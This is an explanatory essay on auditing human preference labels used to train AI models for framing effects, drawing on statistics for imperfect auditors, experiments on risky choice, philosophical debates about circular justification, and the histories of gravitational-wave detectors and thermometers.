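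In the toxicity data, GPT-4 labelled 56.2 per cent of responses as toxic. Treating its measured sensitivity and specificity as minimums gives a range of 50 to 71 per cent for the true share, which contains the experts' figure of 65. Adding the other two models' verdicts and measured accuracies didn't narrow this range. When Chen and colleagues used only the number of models that labelled each response as toxic, and not which ones, the range widened to between 35 and 73 per cent, because the calculation had to use the three models' average accuracy. A developer should therefore record each auditor's verdicts separately.

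The values of a and b must come from outside the audit data, for example from approvals whose state the developer already knows. The developer can't work them out from a second auditor's agreement without knowing something about how the two auditors' errors are related.

The regress recurs here in statistical form because Chen and colleagues used the experts' labels, and experts also see responses under some frame. The screen layout may affect their labels, as it did those of Kern and colleagues' annotators. The minimum values must also hold for the approvals under audit. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested, so an auditor who easily spots crude framing effects may still miss subtle ones.

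### Using partial knowledge of shared errors

Even if the auditors' errors aren't independent, the developer may know something about which auditors share errors. The developer can then add terms for the dependence to the statistical model. Lewis and Torgerson write the probability that two tests both detect a disease as the product of their sensitivities plus a correction for their tendency to succeed or fail together. Each correction adds an unknown, which uses up one free count. Three auditors examining one dataset leave no free counts for corrections. If they examine two datasets and have the same error rates in both, they supply 14 free counts for eight basic unknowns, which leaves six for corrections.

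That is just enough for two corrections per pair of auditors, one among frame-driven approvals and one among sound ones. It leaves nothing for estimating whether all three tend to err together more than the pairs explain, as they might if they shared a frame. Even with enough counts, the solution may not be unique.

Zhang and Martinez add one unknown to represent the correlation between repeated judgments by the same model. This raises the number of judgments needed per item from three to five, because two different solutions can sometimes fit four judgments. The correction worked fairly well on the test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, where 90 per cent of its intervals for the wrongful acceptance rate contained the value from human labels. But it assumes that the correlation has a particular mathematical form and that it is equally strong for both kinds of item.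 The second assumption is false if auditors share a blind spot only for frame-driven approvals.

Patterns of agreement can sometimes show which auditors share errors. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) assume that automatic classifiers belong to groups, and that each group gets its information about the truth from its own hidden source. Classifiers in the same group may make similar mistakes, but the sources err independently. Under this model, agreement within a group follows a different pattern from agreement between groups, and their algorithm uses this difference to detect the groups without correct labels.

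Suppose a developer splits 20 auditors into five groups of four and gives each group different instructions. If one group's instructions make its auditors suspicious of lively prose, those four will probably agree with each other more than the developer would expect from their agreement with the other 16. The developer can then avoid treating their four judgments as independent.

The method can't detect an error that every auditor shares. Jaffe and colleagues note that their model can reproduce Dawid and Skene's by putting every classifier in a single group whose hidden source is the truth. The data would therefore look the same whether that source was the truth or a misleading feature that all the auditors respond to, like the lively prose in the earlier example. Auditors with different backgrounds and instructions help only if at least some of them don't share the error, and the developer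 has to argue for that on other grounds.

### Correcting AI labels against human ones

Other methods rely on a small set of labels that researchers accept as correct. Zhang and Martinez describe two, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both use a random sample of correct labels to measure and remove the errors in a much larger set of AI labels. Because the sample is random, these methods need no assumption about how the AI's errors are related. Errors shared among AI judges, which ruin Dawid and Skene's method, therefore do no harm as long as the small set is correct.

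Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply a similar idea to training. They start with many comparisons labelled by an AI judge and fewer labelled by people. On the comparisons with human labels, they measure how much the training objective changes when they replace the human label with the AI's. They treat this difference as the AI's bias and subtract it from the objective for the larger dataset, after adjusting for differences between the responses in the two sets.

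This is a sensible way to imitate human labels cheaply. However, Xia and colleagues describe the human labels as accurate and compare their results with those of a model trained entirely on human labels, so their method can't detect framing effects in those labels. In the earlier travel example, 70 per cent of raters favoured the lively reply under the "better" wording and 50 per cent under the "worse" wording. If an AI judge favoured it 50 per cent of the time, the correction would show a 20-point error with the first set of human labels and none with the second.

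## Checking audit methods against each other and against known answers

A developer can't use human labels to detect a framing effect that the labels themselves contain, so she might try several audit methods that work in different ways. If a test of what raters understood, a rating of their confidence and a third method all picked out the same approvals, she would have some reason to trust all three. Economists have compared methods this way for choices between gambles, and the methods led to conflicting conclusions.

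### Three methods that disagree

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of finding choices that a person could have made better. It calls a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, who knew what the person wanted and never miscalculated, would have chosen differently. The first method is to look for a specific misconception about the options, the second is to ask people how confident they are, and the third, pattern matching, is to check whether the same pattern of choices appears in a similar task where it is objectively wrong.

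In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices. Some were between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. For example, participants chose between an 80 per cent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average, and a sure amount of either $23 or $25. Someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time, but participants took it about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers divided both chances of winning by five, participants chose the safer option less often. This drop, which economists call the common ratio effect, breaks the independence rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested.

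Either habit could be a genuine preference or a mistake. To look for misconceptions, the researchers had one group fill in a table of chances and prizes before each choice, and flagged the choice if the table contained an error. They had a second group rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and flagged any choice rated below 50. Each method flagged about 11 per cent of choices.

| Method | Took the safe option: unflagged | Took the safe option: flagged | Common ratio effect: unflagged | Common ratio effect: flagged |
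|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 75% | 67% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Low confidence | 78% | 43% | 19 points | −15 points |

If the habits were mistakes, they should be weaker in the unflagged choices, but they are stronger there. The confidence method suggests that people without them are the ones making mistakes.

Pattern matching leads to the opposite conclusion. Participants also faced riskless versions of the gambles, in which every outcome paid the same amount, which they had to work out from a formula such as $0.8 × 30. The right answer was the larger amount. The second group still chose the option that corresponded to the sure amount 64 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the real gambles. The common ratio effect was 14 points in the riskless tasks and 17 in the real ones. If the same errors are responsible in both, the habits are mistakes.

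The first two methods used different participants, so this comparison shows what they imply about the two habits but not how often the two methods would flag the same choice.

### What the first two methods assume

Looking for misconceptions works only if the researchers ask about the facts that matter. In the riskless tasks, checking the table for errors caught about 75 per cent of the wrong choices but also flagged 17 per cent of the right ones. Some people filled in the table correctly and then picked the smaller amount, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic. Longer questionnaires would not necessarily help. If someone doesn't care about a lottery's average payoff, getting the average wrong is no evidence that she chose badly.

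The confidence method assumes that people who report low confidence think they may have decided badly. Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for their doubts. For the real gambles, a top-rated reason implied a poor decision in only 22 per cent of cases. In half of the cases, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky, but a person can be sure that a bet is worth taking without being confident of winning it. For the riskless tasks, the share of cases in which a top-rated reason implied a poor decision was 52 per cent, so the same confidence question meant different things in different tasks. When the researchers tried a more precise wording of the question on 349 other people, the figure for real gambles was 38 per cent.

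A rater might similarly report low confidence because two replies are about equally good. That would be useful to know, but it would not show that the wording had swayed her.

### Oprea's riskless copies of gambles

Pattern matching is more attractive for an audit because arithmetic provides an external standard for the answers. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, used this method to question some of the best-known findings about risk. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning money and undervalue large ones, and to do the reverse for losses. They also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Many economists have treated these tendencies as tastes for risk.

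Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. Under the lottery rule, a participant received the contents of one box opened at random. Under the other rule, she received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls this a deterministic mirror. Valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever a person feels about risk.

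Each of the 184 participants in the main experiment valued both versions of 12 tasks. The pattern of over- and undervaluing was about 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80 per cent as strong. People who showed these tendencies strongly in one version usually did so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour comes from shortcuts people use when something is hard to value.

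Using 4 boxes instead of 100 changed little, so the arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Among students with five times the usual incentives, however, the two tendencies were only 82 and 54 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Having participants state their values through another standard procedure instead of a list of prices changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

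### Confusion, carelessness or a shared cause

Critics argued that many participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75 per cent of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The remaining 25 per cent mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern for lotteries.

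Carelessness could also produce the pattern. Someone who marks a scale from $0 to $25 at random will average about $12.50, which is too high for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and too low for a 90 per cent chance. She will make the same errors with lotteries and mirrors, so her answers will raise the correlation between them. Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, reports on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent values, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of a prize above a 90 per cent chance of it. In earlier studies, about 3 per cent did.

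Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still differed from the correct value in the usual direction, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated. He also argues that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each error before continuing, and that error rates fell by more than half as they did so. He thinks the errors mostly reflect low effort, which is part of his own explanation.

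The experiments by Bernheim and colleagues support the critics on the main point. The researchers report in their tables which participants mistook a riskless task for a gamble. They also tried reminding people, in a red box on the screen, that the task involved no risk. The table gives results for riskless tasks only. Without any bias, people would choose the "safe" option 50 per cent of the time and the common ratio effect would be zero.

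| Riskless tasks | Chose the "safe" option | "Common ratio effect" | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in after all choices | 64% | 14 points | 24% |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 55% | 6 points | 11% |
| – where the person saw a risk | 71% | 23 points | 35% |
| – where the person saw no risk | 53% | 4 points | 7% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 56% | 8 points | 20% |
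| Format close to Oprea's | 60% | 4 points | 31% |
| The same format with a reminder | 53% | 2 points | 27% |

In the real gambles, people chose the safe option 74 to 78 per cent of the time in all of these conditions. Measures that made the absence of risk clearer therefore weakened the pattern in the riskless tasks but barely changed it in the real gambles, which is hard to explain if both patterns come from the same mistake. In the last row, people still made many wrong choices, but those choices no longer favoured the safe option much. An auditor who counted errors without noting their direction would have missed this difference.

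Carelessness doesn't explain the results for real gambles in these experiments either, because participants who answered every comprehension question correctly took the safe option slightly more often than the others did. Oprea found somewhat weaker patterns among such participants in his data, so the evidence on this point conflicts.

Bernheim and colleagues set out six explanations for a match between the two kinds of task. Three would make the choices in real gambles mistakes, for example if people used the same faulty shortcut in both, and three would not. The evidence favoured the explanation that people misread the riskless tasks as risky. There was weaker support for two others, which were that some people may have fallen back on their taste for risk to avoid doing the sums, and that some may have distrusted their sums and avoided the option that required them.

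Wakker (2025) raises a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. He accepts that riskless tasks can produce the same irrational patterns, but denies that this makes them any less a feature of people's attitudes to risk. Kahneman and Tversky had traced the patterns to general principles of perception and regarded some of the patterns' consequences as unacceptable. A similar caution applies to raters. A rater who likes lively writing may overlook wrong train times in a lively reply and also prefer lively bedtime stories, but only the first is a mistake.

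### Planting items with known answers

A developer could adapt the idea by adding items with checkable answers to the annotation queue. Suppose she writes pairs of travel replies in which one reply has two wrong train times, and asks raters which reply is more accurate. A random half of the raters see a lively version of the inaccurate reply, while the rest see two plain replies. She can check against the timetable that the errors are the same in both versions, and nobody has to decide whether liveliness is a merit because the question is only about accuracy. Judging whether the versions are equivalent is therefore much easier than it was for the two app prompts in PluriHarms.

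If raters pick the inaccurate reply 35 per cent of the time when it is lively and 15 per cent when it is plain, the lively style adds 20 percentage points to the error rate. Assuming that liveliness never helps anyone spot an error, the style causes 20 of every 35 wrong picks under the lively version, and the other 15 would have happened anyway. Checking picks against the timetable alone can identify the wrong ones, but not which of them the style caused.

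The developer can then test her auditors. She has some raters judge both versions several weeks apart, with a few pairs repeated unchanged to measure random variation. She then gives the auditors one judgment from each rater and uses the auditors' verdicts to estimate the sensitivity and specificity that the bounds for imperfect auditors require. Because she planted the errors herself, she doesn't have to search for them as Hosking and colleagues did.

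Raters can misread planted items, much as Oprea's participants may have misread the mirrors. If a rater ignores the word "accurate" and picks the reply she would rather receive, her choice of the lively reply may express a preference. The developer could ask her to point out any wrong train time, or remind her that only accuracy counts. But if the reminder appeared only on planted items, raters could easily recognise them and might take more care with them than with the rest. The developer should therefore put the same reminder on every question about accuracy.

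### Whether the calibration carries over

To use these figures elsewhere, the developer has to assume that auditors perform about as well on ordinary items as on planted ones. If this transfer assumption is wrong, the estimated share of frame-driven approvals can be far off. Suppose an auditor flags 22 per cent of approvals on questions of tone, including 10 per cent of the sound ones. If she catches 75 per cent of frame-driven approvals, about 18 per cent of all approvals are frame-driven. If she catches only 25 per cent, the figure is 80 per cent.

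A drop that large is possible. In the riskless tasks, the tables of Bernheim and colleagues caught about 75 per cent of wrong choices. The real gambles had no right answers, so the researchers looked for contradictions, in which someone chose a bet over a higher sure amount but chose a lower sure amount over the same bet. The tables caught only 25 per cent of these. The comparison is loose, because there were only about 100 contradictions and some may have come from people who hardly cared which option they got. Still, a developer who had calibrated the method on riskless tasks would have had no warning of the drop.

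The assumption is most plausible when the ordinary items also have answers that could be looked up, even if nobody has done so yet. Checking hotel prices is much like checking planted train times, and a programmer can run ordinary code just as she runs code with a planted bug. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but the developer can test this by checking a random sample of ordinary items.

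Checking raters against known answers works much less well for tone, political balance and harm. Liveliness may make a reply better, so a rater swayed by it has not necessarily made a mistake. A planted misquotation tests whether raters check quotations, but not whether they notice that one party got the better arguments. Raters who spot a wrong number for a crisis line may still disagree about whether a blunt reply would hurt someone who is grieving. Bernheim and colleagues make a related point about sugary drinks. Researchers can show that a person misunderstands the health risks, but they can't use further facts to prove her wrong if she knows the risks and still thinks the drink is worth it.

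The developer also can't justify her planted items by showing that they produce the same pattern as the items under audit. Bernheim and colleagues warn that this would be circular, and that researchers who choose matching tasks currently have to rely on "impressionistic judgments".

The most direct way to test the assumption is to have raters answer questions about tone under two wordings that the developer considers equivalent, and see which approvals change. If an auditor catches 75 per cent of the unstable approvals on planted items but only 25 per cent on tone, the calibration has failed. Similar rates on both would support using the calibration for unstable approvals, though not for stable biases.

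The developer could also try to reduce the effect of style on planted items, perhaps by warning raters about confident prose, and see whether the effect on other items shrinks too. If it doesn't, the two effects probably have different causes, as the red reminders suggested for gambles. A correlation between raters' susceptibility on the two kinds of item would be weaker evidence of a shared cause, since careless raters may do badly on both.

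She could also ask raters how they reached their answers. In one experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, 82 per cent of participants said they had done calculations in the riskless tasks, but only 48 per cent said so for the real gambles. If raters look up facts for planted items but judge tone by feel, there is little reason to expect the same error rates on both.

An easier first test uses only checkable items. The developer could calibrate her auditors on train times, predict how well they will do on code, and then run the code to check the prediction. If the calibration figures don't carry over from one factual task to another, she has no good reason to use them for political balance or harm, though success would not show that they hold for tone.

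## Philosophical arguments on whether the circle can be broken

When people can't look up or calculate the answer to a question, a developer can check human judgments only against other judgments. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone can be justified in trusting a way of judging under these conditions. Most of them ask about all human knowledge, which is broader than a developer needs, but their arguments help distinguish circularity that makes a check worthless from circularity that does little harm.

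### The three options of ancient scepticism

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written in the second or third century CE, Sextus Empiricus describes five ways of arguing that people should suspend judgment. Two of them give reasons for doubt, namely that people disagree endlessly and that things appear differently depending on who is judging and what else that person perceives. A framing effect is a good example of an appearance that depends on what else the person perceives.

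The other three apply when someone offers a proof to settle the doubt. The person can keep proving things forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something unproved. Each has a counterpart in an audit.

| Option | What happens in a feedback audit |
|---|---|
| Go on for ever | A second auditor checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on |
| Argue in a circle | A developer trusts a model judge because it agrees with human raters, then uses it to check human raters |
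| Stop without proof | A developer declares one set of labels correct and measures all the others against it |

Sextus's example of a circle is much like the one with the model judge. Suppose people disagree about something they perceive. Another perception won't settle the matter, because they are arguing about whether to trust perception. Reasoning won't settle it either, because people dispute reasoning too, and anyone who defends it by appealing to perception is relying on what was already in dispute.

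He has several objections to stopping without proof. An opponent can assume the opposite with equal right. And if assumptions are allowed, one could just assume the conclusion. By the same reasoning, a developer running an audit could assume that the raters' approvals are sound instead of assuming that a small set of expert labels is correct.

Sextus's objection wrongly treats all assumptions as equally good. A developer who assumes that a printed timetable is right takes a small risk, and any passenger could expose a mistake. If she assumes that 10,000 approvals are free of framing effects, she relies on the assumption that the experiments give her most reason to doubt. The objection is stronger against labels that nobody could show to be wrong, such as a specialist's ruling that one reply is more tactful than another.

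Sextus recommends suspending judgment, but a developer who does so still has to include the disputed approvals in training or leave them out, and either choice may change the model.

### Starting from a rule or from clear cases

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, borrows an image from Descartes, who compared beliefs to a pile of apples in which the bad ones infect the good. People can sort apples because they already know what a bad apple looks like. To sort beliefs, they need a method, and some methods are bad. The obvious way to test a method is to see whether it picks out the good beliefs, but that requires already knowing which beliefs are good.

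Chisholm separates two questions, which in an audit would be "Which approvals are frame-driven?" and "How can anyone tell whether an approval is frame-driven?" A sceptic holds that answering either question requires first answering the other, so neither can be answered. Chisholm calls people who begin with a general rule "methodists" and people who begin with particular cases "particularists".

Ghafouri and colleagues' filter for inconsistent raters is methodist in this sense. It starts from the rule that stable raters give similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Chisholm complains that such rules are sweeping and that nobody explains why we should adopt one rather than another. He also thinks they can exclude things we do know. David Hume's rule that knowledge must come from sensation left him unable to say whether trees or houses exist. The filter has a similar fault if it removes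 raters for noticing real differences between prompts.

Chisholm prefers particularism, siding with G. E. Moore, who held up his hand and said he would reject any philosophical theory that implied he couldn't know it was a hand. The PRISM rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" as both 10 and 100 is a similar case, because we can see without a theory of preference that the two scores can't both be a good guide to the reply's quality. An auditor could collect such cases, work out a rule that fits them, and apply it to approvals that are harder to classify.

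This is a sensible way to begin, but it gives an auditor little help with framing. The greeting is a clear case of instability, and its wording didn't change. Tversky and Kahneman's gambles are a clear case of framing, since arithmetic shows that most people chose the worse combination. But clear cases tend to involve arithmetic or identical text, and a rule that fits them may fail on the two prompts about a nuclear reactor, where the wording changed and perhaps the intent did too. An auditor can also be wrong about a case that seems clear, as with the two PluriHarms questions about Goldman Sachs.

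Chisholm also proposes that we trust our senses unless something about the particular occasion gives us reason to doubt them, such as a memory of having been drugged. Knowing that illusions happen isn't enough. If we applied this rule to raters, a developer could accept most approvals by default. She couldn't accept approvals that way if they were given under a wording that experiments have shown to change many answers, because she would then have a specific reason to doubt them.

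Chisholm concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and he thinks this is as true of the sceptic and the methodist as it is of him. He says the fact that we do know many things counts in his favour.

### Whether a source can vouch for itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, defends a kind of circular argument. Suppose someone examines a large sample of beliefs based on sense perception, finds that 97 per cent were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. To check the belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, for example, she has to look out of the window, look at a photograph or read an instrument. Alston calls her argument epistemically circular because she relies on perception to collect every piece of evidence for its reliability, even though that reliability isn't one of her premises.

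Alston argues that her conclusion can be justified anyway. His argument depends on the principle that people are justified in believing what their senses show them unless they have a strong enough reason not to. If this is true, she doesn't have to establish that her senses are reliable before she can justifiably believe that she saw a goldfinch. Her premises are then justified, and she can use them to support a conclusion about perception in general. If someone insists that she also needs a justified belief that her senses are reliable, Alston replies that the same person could then demand a further justified belief that this larger set of conditions is reliable, and so on without end. Since the demand has to stop somewhere, it may as well stop before the first of these extra beliefs is required.

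Alston admits two limits to his argument. First, it can't rationally persuade someone who truly distrusts perception, since that person won't accept the premises. Second, no one can justify a belief, then every premise behind it, then every premise behind those, and so on. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any one belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

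The second point helps developers somewhat, because it means that an audit isn't defective merely for leaving something unproved. The rest of the argument helps them less. People can't learn about their surroundings without using their senses at some stage, so they have to accept circular support for trusting them, but a developer who distrusts answers to "Which response is better?" can ask a different question. Alston's principle also makes an exception for strong reasons to doubt, and a developer has one whenever experiments show that a wording sways people.

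A more general objection is that principles like Alston's let people use any source to establish its own reliability. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver named Roxanne, who has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. One day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. She does the same every day, whatever the reading, and ends up with a perfect record for the gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Her reasoning is clearly flawed, even if the gauge happens to be accurate.

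Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, applies the objection to perception. A man with no idea whether his colour vision is reliable asks a friend to hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked. He does the same with the other cards, and by the end he has found no errors. But he could have predicted this result before seeing any cards, and he would have got it even if red things looked green to him, so the test can't have confirmed that his vision is reliable.

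An auditor who rereads each pair of replies under the raters' own wording bootstraps in the same way. She will sometimes disagree with the raters, because some click the wrong button or don't read to the end, so her agreement is some evidence against carelessness. Cohen similarly concedes that the man with the cards might have noticed their colours seeming to keep changing, so the fact that they didn't gives him a little evidence. But if the same wording sways both the auditor and the raters, she has no comparable warning of it.

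Roxanne could have checked the gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum points out that philosophers often ask for an "independent" check like this without explaining what makes it independent. Roxanne would read the dipstick with the same eyes that read the gauge. The check is presumably good enough because she doubts the gauge but not her eyes, and a fault in the gauge can't affect the dipstick. In an audit, independence would also depend on the suspected fault. Two people who speak the same language and grew up in the same town may be independent enough to check the effect of screen order if they see the replies in different orders. But if both learned at school to prefer confident prose, they are a poor check on that preference.

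Philosophers haven't settled which theories of knowledge the bootstrapping objection refutes. Titelbaum mentions an argument by James Van Cleve that any theory immune to the objection will be vulnerable to scepticism, while *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to answer it. A developer doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because both sides would tell her to use an independent check if she has one.

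### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

An auditor doesn't have to give priority to either rules or cases. Nelson Goodman suggested in 1955 that we justify rules of inference by adjusting the rules and the inferences we accept to each other. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't believe, and drop a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls used the same procedure for moral principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium.

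The PluriHarms audit would have benefited from a round of reflective equilibrium, because the researcher's verdict on the two app prompts conflicted with the principle that a stated safety purpose reduces harm. The researcher would have to give up the verdict or restrict the principle, perhaps to requests where the stated purpose changes what a good answer would contain. Either change would make the audit easier to criticise, because readers could see which principle decided each pair.

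The standard objection is that a set of prejudices can also be in equilibrium. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, both as a rule and in particular cases. Goodman's test would then justify it for them. Auditors who like confident prose could similarly adopt the principle that good replies sound confident. Their principle would fit their verdicts, so adjusting each to fit the other would not reveal a problem.

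Defenders usually answer that we should consider everything else we know, an approach they call wide reflective equilibrium. For an audit, this would include Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in confident replies. Auditors who accept that finding have to reconsider their principle. Their reason for doing so comes mostly from outside evidence, which was obtained by looking up facts. There is much less evidence of that kind on questions such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user.

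### A detector that nobody could check against the truth

Physicists faced a similar circle when they tried to detect gravitational waves. In 1969, Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed a good detector to learn whether there were waves to find, but they needed to know whether there were waves to find in order to judge whether a detector was good. The sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the dispute and described it in *Changing Order* (1985), called this problem the experimenters' regress. He concluded that experiments alone could not have ended the argument, and that physicists' opinions of each other's competence helped to end it.

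Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history and philosophy of experiments, replied in 1994 that the critics had calibrated their detectors on other signals, by putting pulses of known energy into the bars and checking whether the equipment registered them. Their analysis method found these pulses more easily than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his method was better at finding. Some critics then analysed their own data with his method and still found no waves.

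They also discovered a mistake in Weber's report that his detector and one in Rochester, New York, registered signals at the same moments. The two laboratories had labelled their data in different time zones, so the signals he matched were more than four hours apart. His procedure could therefore probably find matching signals in any two recordings.

The calibration pulses correspond to planted items in an audit, and Weber's answer corresponds to the objection that planted items may not resemble ordinary ones. Franklin's reply is convincing because the critics didn't rely on the pulses alone. They also tried Weber's method, which could have proved them wrong. If a colleague objects that wrong train times are a poor test of how raters judge tone, a developer can likewise ask which method would be fair and run that one as well. Collins is still right that somebody has to judge whether a calibration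 signal is similar enough to the real thing. The physicists in Weber's case knew far more about how a bar responds to a pulse of energy than anyone knows about how a rater responds to a lively sentence.

### How thermometers improved without a correct one to copy

The history of the thermometer is more encouraging. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people built an accurate thermometer without already having one to compare it with.

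People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. Still, people could tell boiling water from snow. Early instruments showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, and people accepted them because they agreed with touch in clear cases like that. They could then use the instruments to correct touch. In the lukewarm water, the liquid in the tube stands at the same height whichever hand you use, so they concluded that the sensations in their hands were misleading.

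To put numbers on the scale, instrument makers needed something that always happens at the same temperature. The boiling point of water, an obvious candidate, turned out to vary. One eighteenth-century thermometer has two marks for it, eight degrees Fahrenheit apart, one for water beginning to boil and one for water boiling vehemently. After Jean-André De Luc carefully removed the air from some water, it didn't boil until it reached about 112 degrees Celsius. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead, because the steam's temperature was much steadier. The committee could establish this without a correct scale, just by checking whether the liquid in the tube came back to the same place.

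The next problem was how to measure temperatures between the fixed points. Thermometers filled with mercury and with alcohol agree in ice and in steam, because their makers mark them there, but halfway up the scale they differ by several degrees. De Luc tried to decide between them by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to reach the midpoint. Mercury came closest. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and nobody could test that without a thermometer they already trusted.

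In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. He reasoned that a body can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type should agree. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, where the reading depended on the kind of glass in the tube. Air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he changed the density of the air inside. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, since they might all have been wrong together, but it was a good reason to stop using mercury for precise work at high temperatures. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature in a way that didn't depend on any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to estimate how far gas thermometers departed from the new definition, and physicists corrected the readings accordingly. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration.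 People start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

Framing audits have a few of the things that made this possible. Ordinary judgment gives them a rough starting point that is adequate for extreme cases. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for instance, nearly always gave a lower rating to a reply that answered the wrong prompt. Such cases could serve as fixed points if raters gave the same verdict under every wording. But mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at the fixed points and still differed between them. Two auditing methods could likewise classify every obvious case alike and disagree about the subtle ones, where a developer most needs help.

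A researcher could also use Regnault's test for thermometers. If small changes to an auditor's instructions alter many of the verdicts, she can reject that way of auditing without knowing which verdicts were right. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a similar test on a model judge, with mixed results. Passing the test wouldn't prove an audit correct, just as it didn't prove air thermometers correct, but she could discard the worst methods and see whether the rest began to converge.

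The comparison with thermometers is weakest where it relies on Regnault's assumption that there is a single temperature to find. The number of wrong train times in a reply is a fact, so when two audits of accuracy disagree, at least one is mistaken. If raters have no preference about tone apart from the wording that prompts it, two audits of tone could disagree without either being wrong. I therefore expect audits of factual approvals to improve roughly as thermometers did. Audits of tone may become more consistent without becoming more accurate, since there may be no fixed preference to measure.

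### Whether the check could have failed

Roxanne's record for her gauge, the colour cards and Weber's matching signals all have the same defect, which is that the result would probably have looked just as good if the conclusion had been false. Titelbaum gives a precise account of the worst cases, which he calls no-lose investigations. They meet three conditions:

- Before investigating, the person has no justification for believing the claim.
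- She knows that the investigation won't give her justification for believing the opposite.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and convincingly if he doesn't. The jester is a ladies' man and all his stories are true, but the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard equally good stories if the jester had no conquests. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification should allow investigations like this.

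Whether a check is a real test depends on what the investigator can rule out in advance. Someone who drills for oil and finds it has made a real test, even though the oil was there all along, because she couldn't rule out a dry well before drilling. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an approval may likewise have tested it properly, but to judge whether she did, a developer has to ask what she would have said about a bad approval.

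This gives a usable criterion: a check supports a judgment only if it could have come out against it. The possibility has to be connected to the judgment's being wrong, though. An auditor who flags approvals by tossing a coin will come out against plenty of them, and her verdicts are worthless. How much an approval gains from passing a check depends on a comparison of two rates:

odds that it is sound after passing = odds before × (share of sound approvals that pass / share of frame-driven approvals that pass).

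In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, 800 were sound and 200 were frame-driven, so the odds that an approval was sound were 4 to 1 before any audit. The independent auditor passes 90 per cent of the sound approvals and 30 per cent of the frame-driven ones. Sound approvals are therefore three times as likely to pass, which raises the odds to 12 to 1 among those that do. The auditor who shares the raters' frame passes 90 and 80 per cent, which raises the odds only to 4.5 to 1. The auditor who tosses a coin passes both kinds at the same rate, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

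The developer doesn't know these rates for questions of tone, but she can set up a check that an auditor could fail. She can reuse the experiment with two groups of 500 raters, in which the lively travel reply won 350 approvals under the "better" wording and 250 under the "worse" wording. If nobody reacted against the frame, about 100 of the 350 approvals are frame-driven and none of the 250 are. She mixes all 600 approvals, hides which wording each rater saw, and gives them to an auditor with the raters' reasons.

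| Auditor | Flags among the 350 | Flags among the 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of frame-driven approvals | 95 (27%) | 25 (10%) |
| Catches 20% | 45 (13%) | 25 (10%) |
| Can't tell them apart | 35 (10%) | 25 (10%) |

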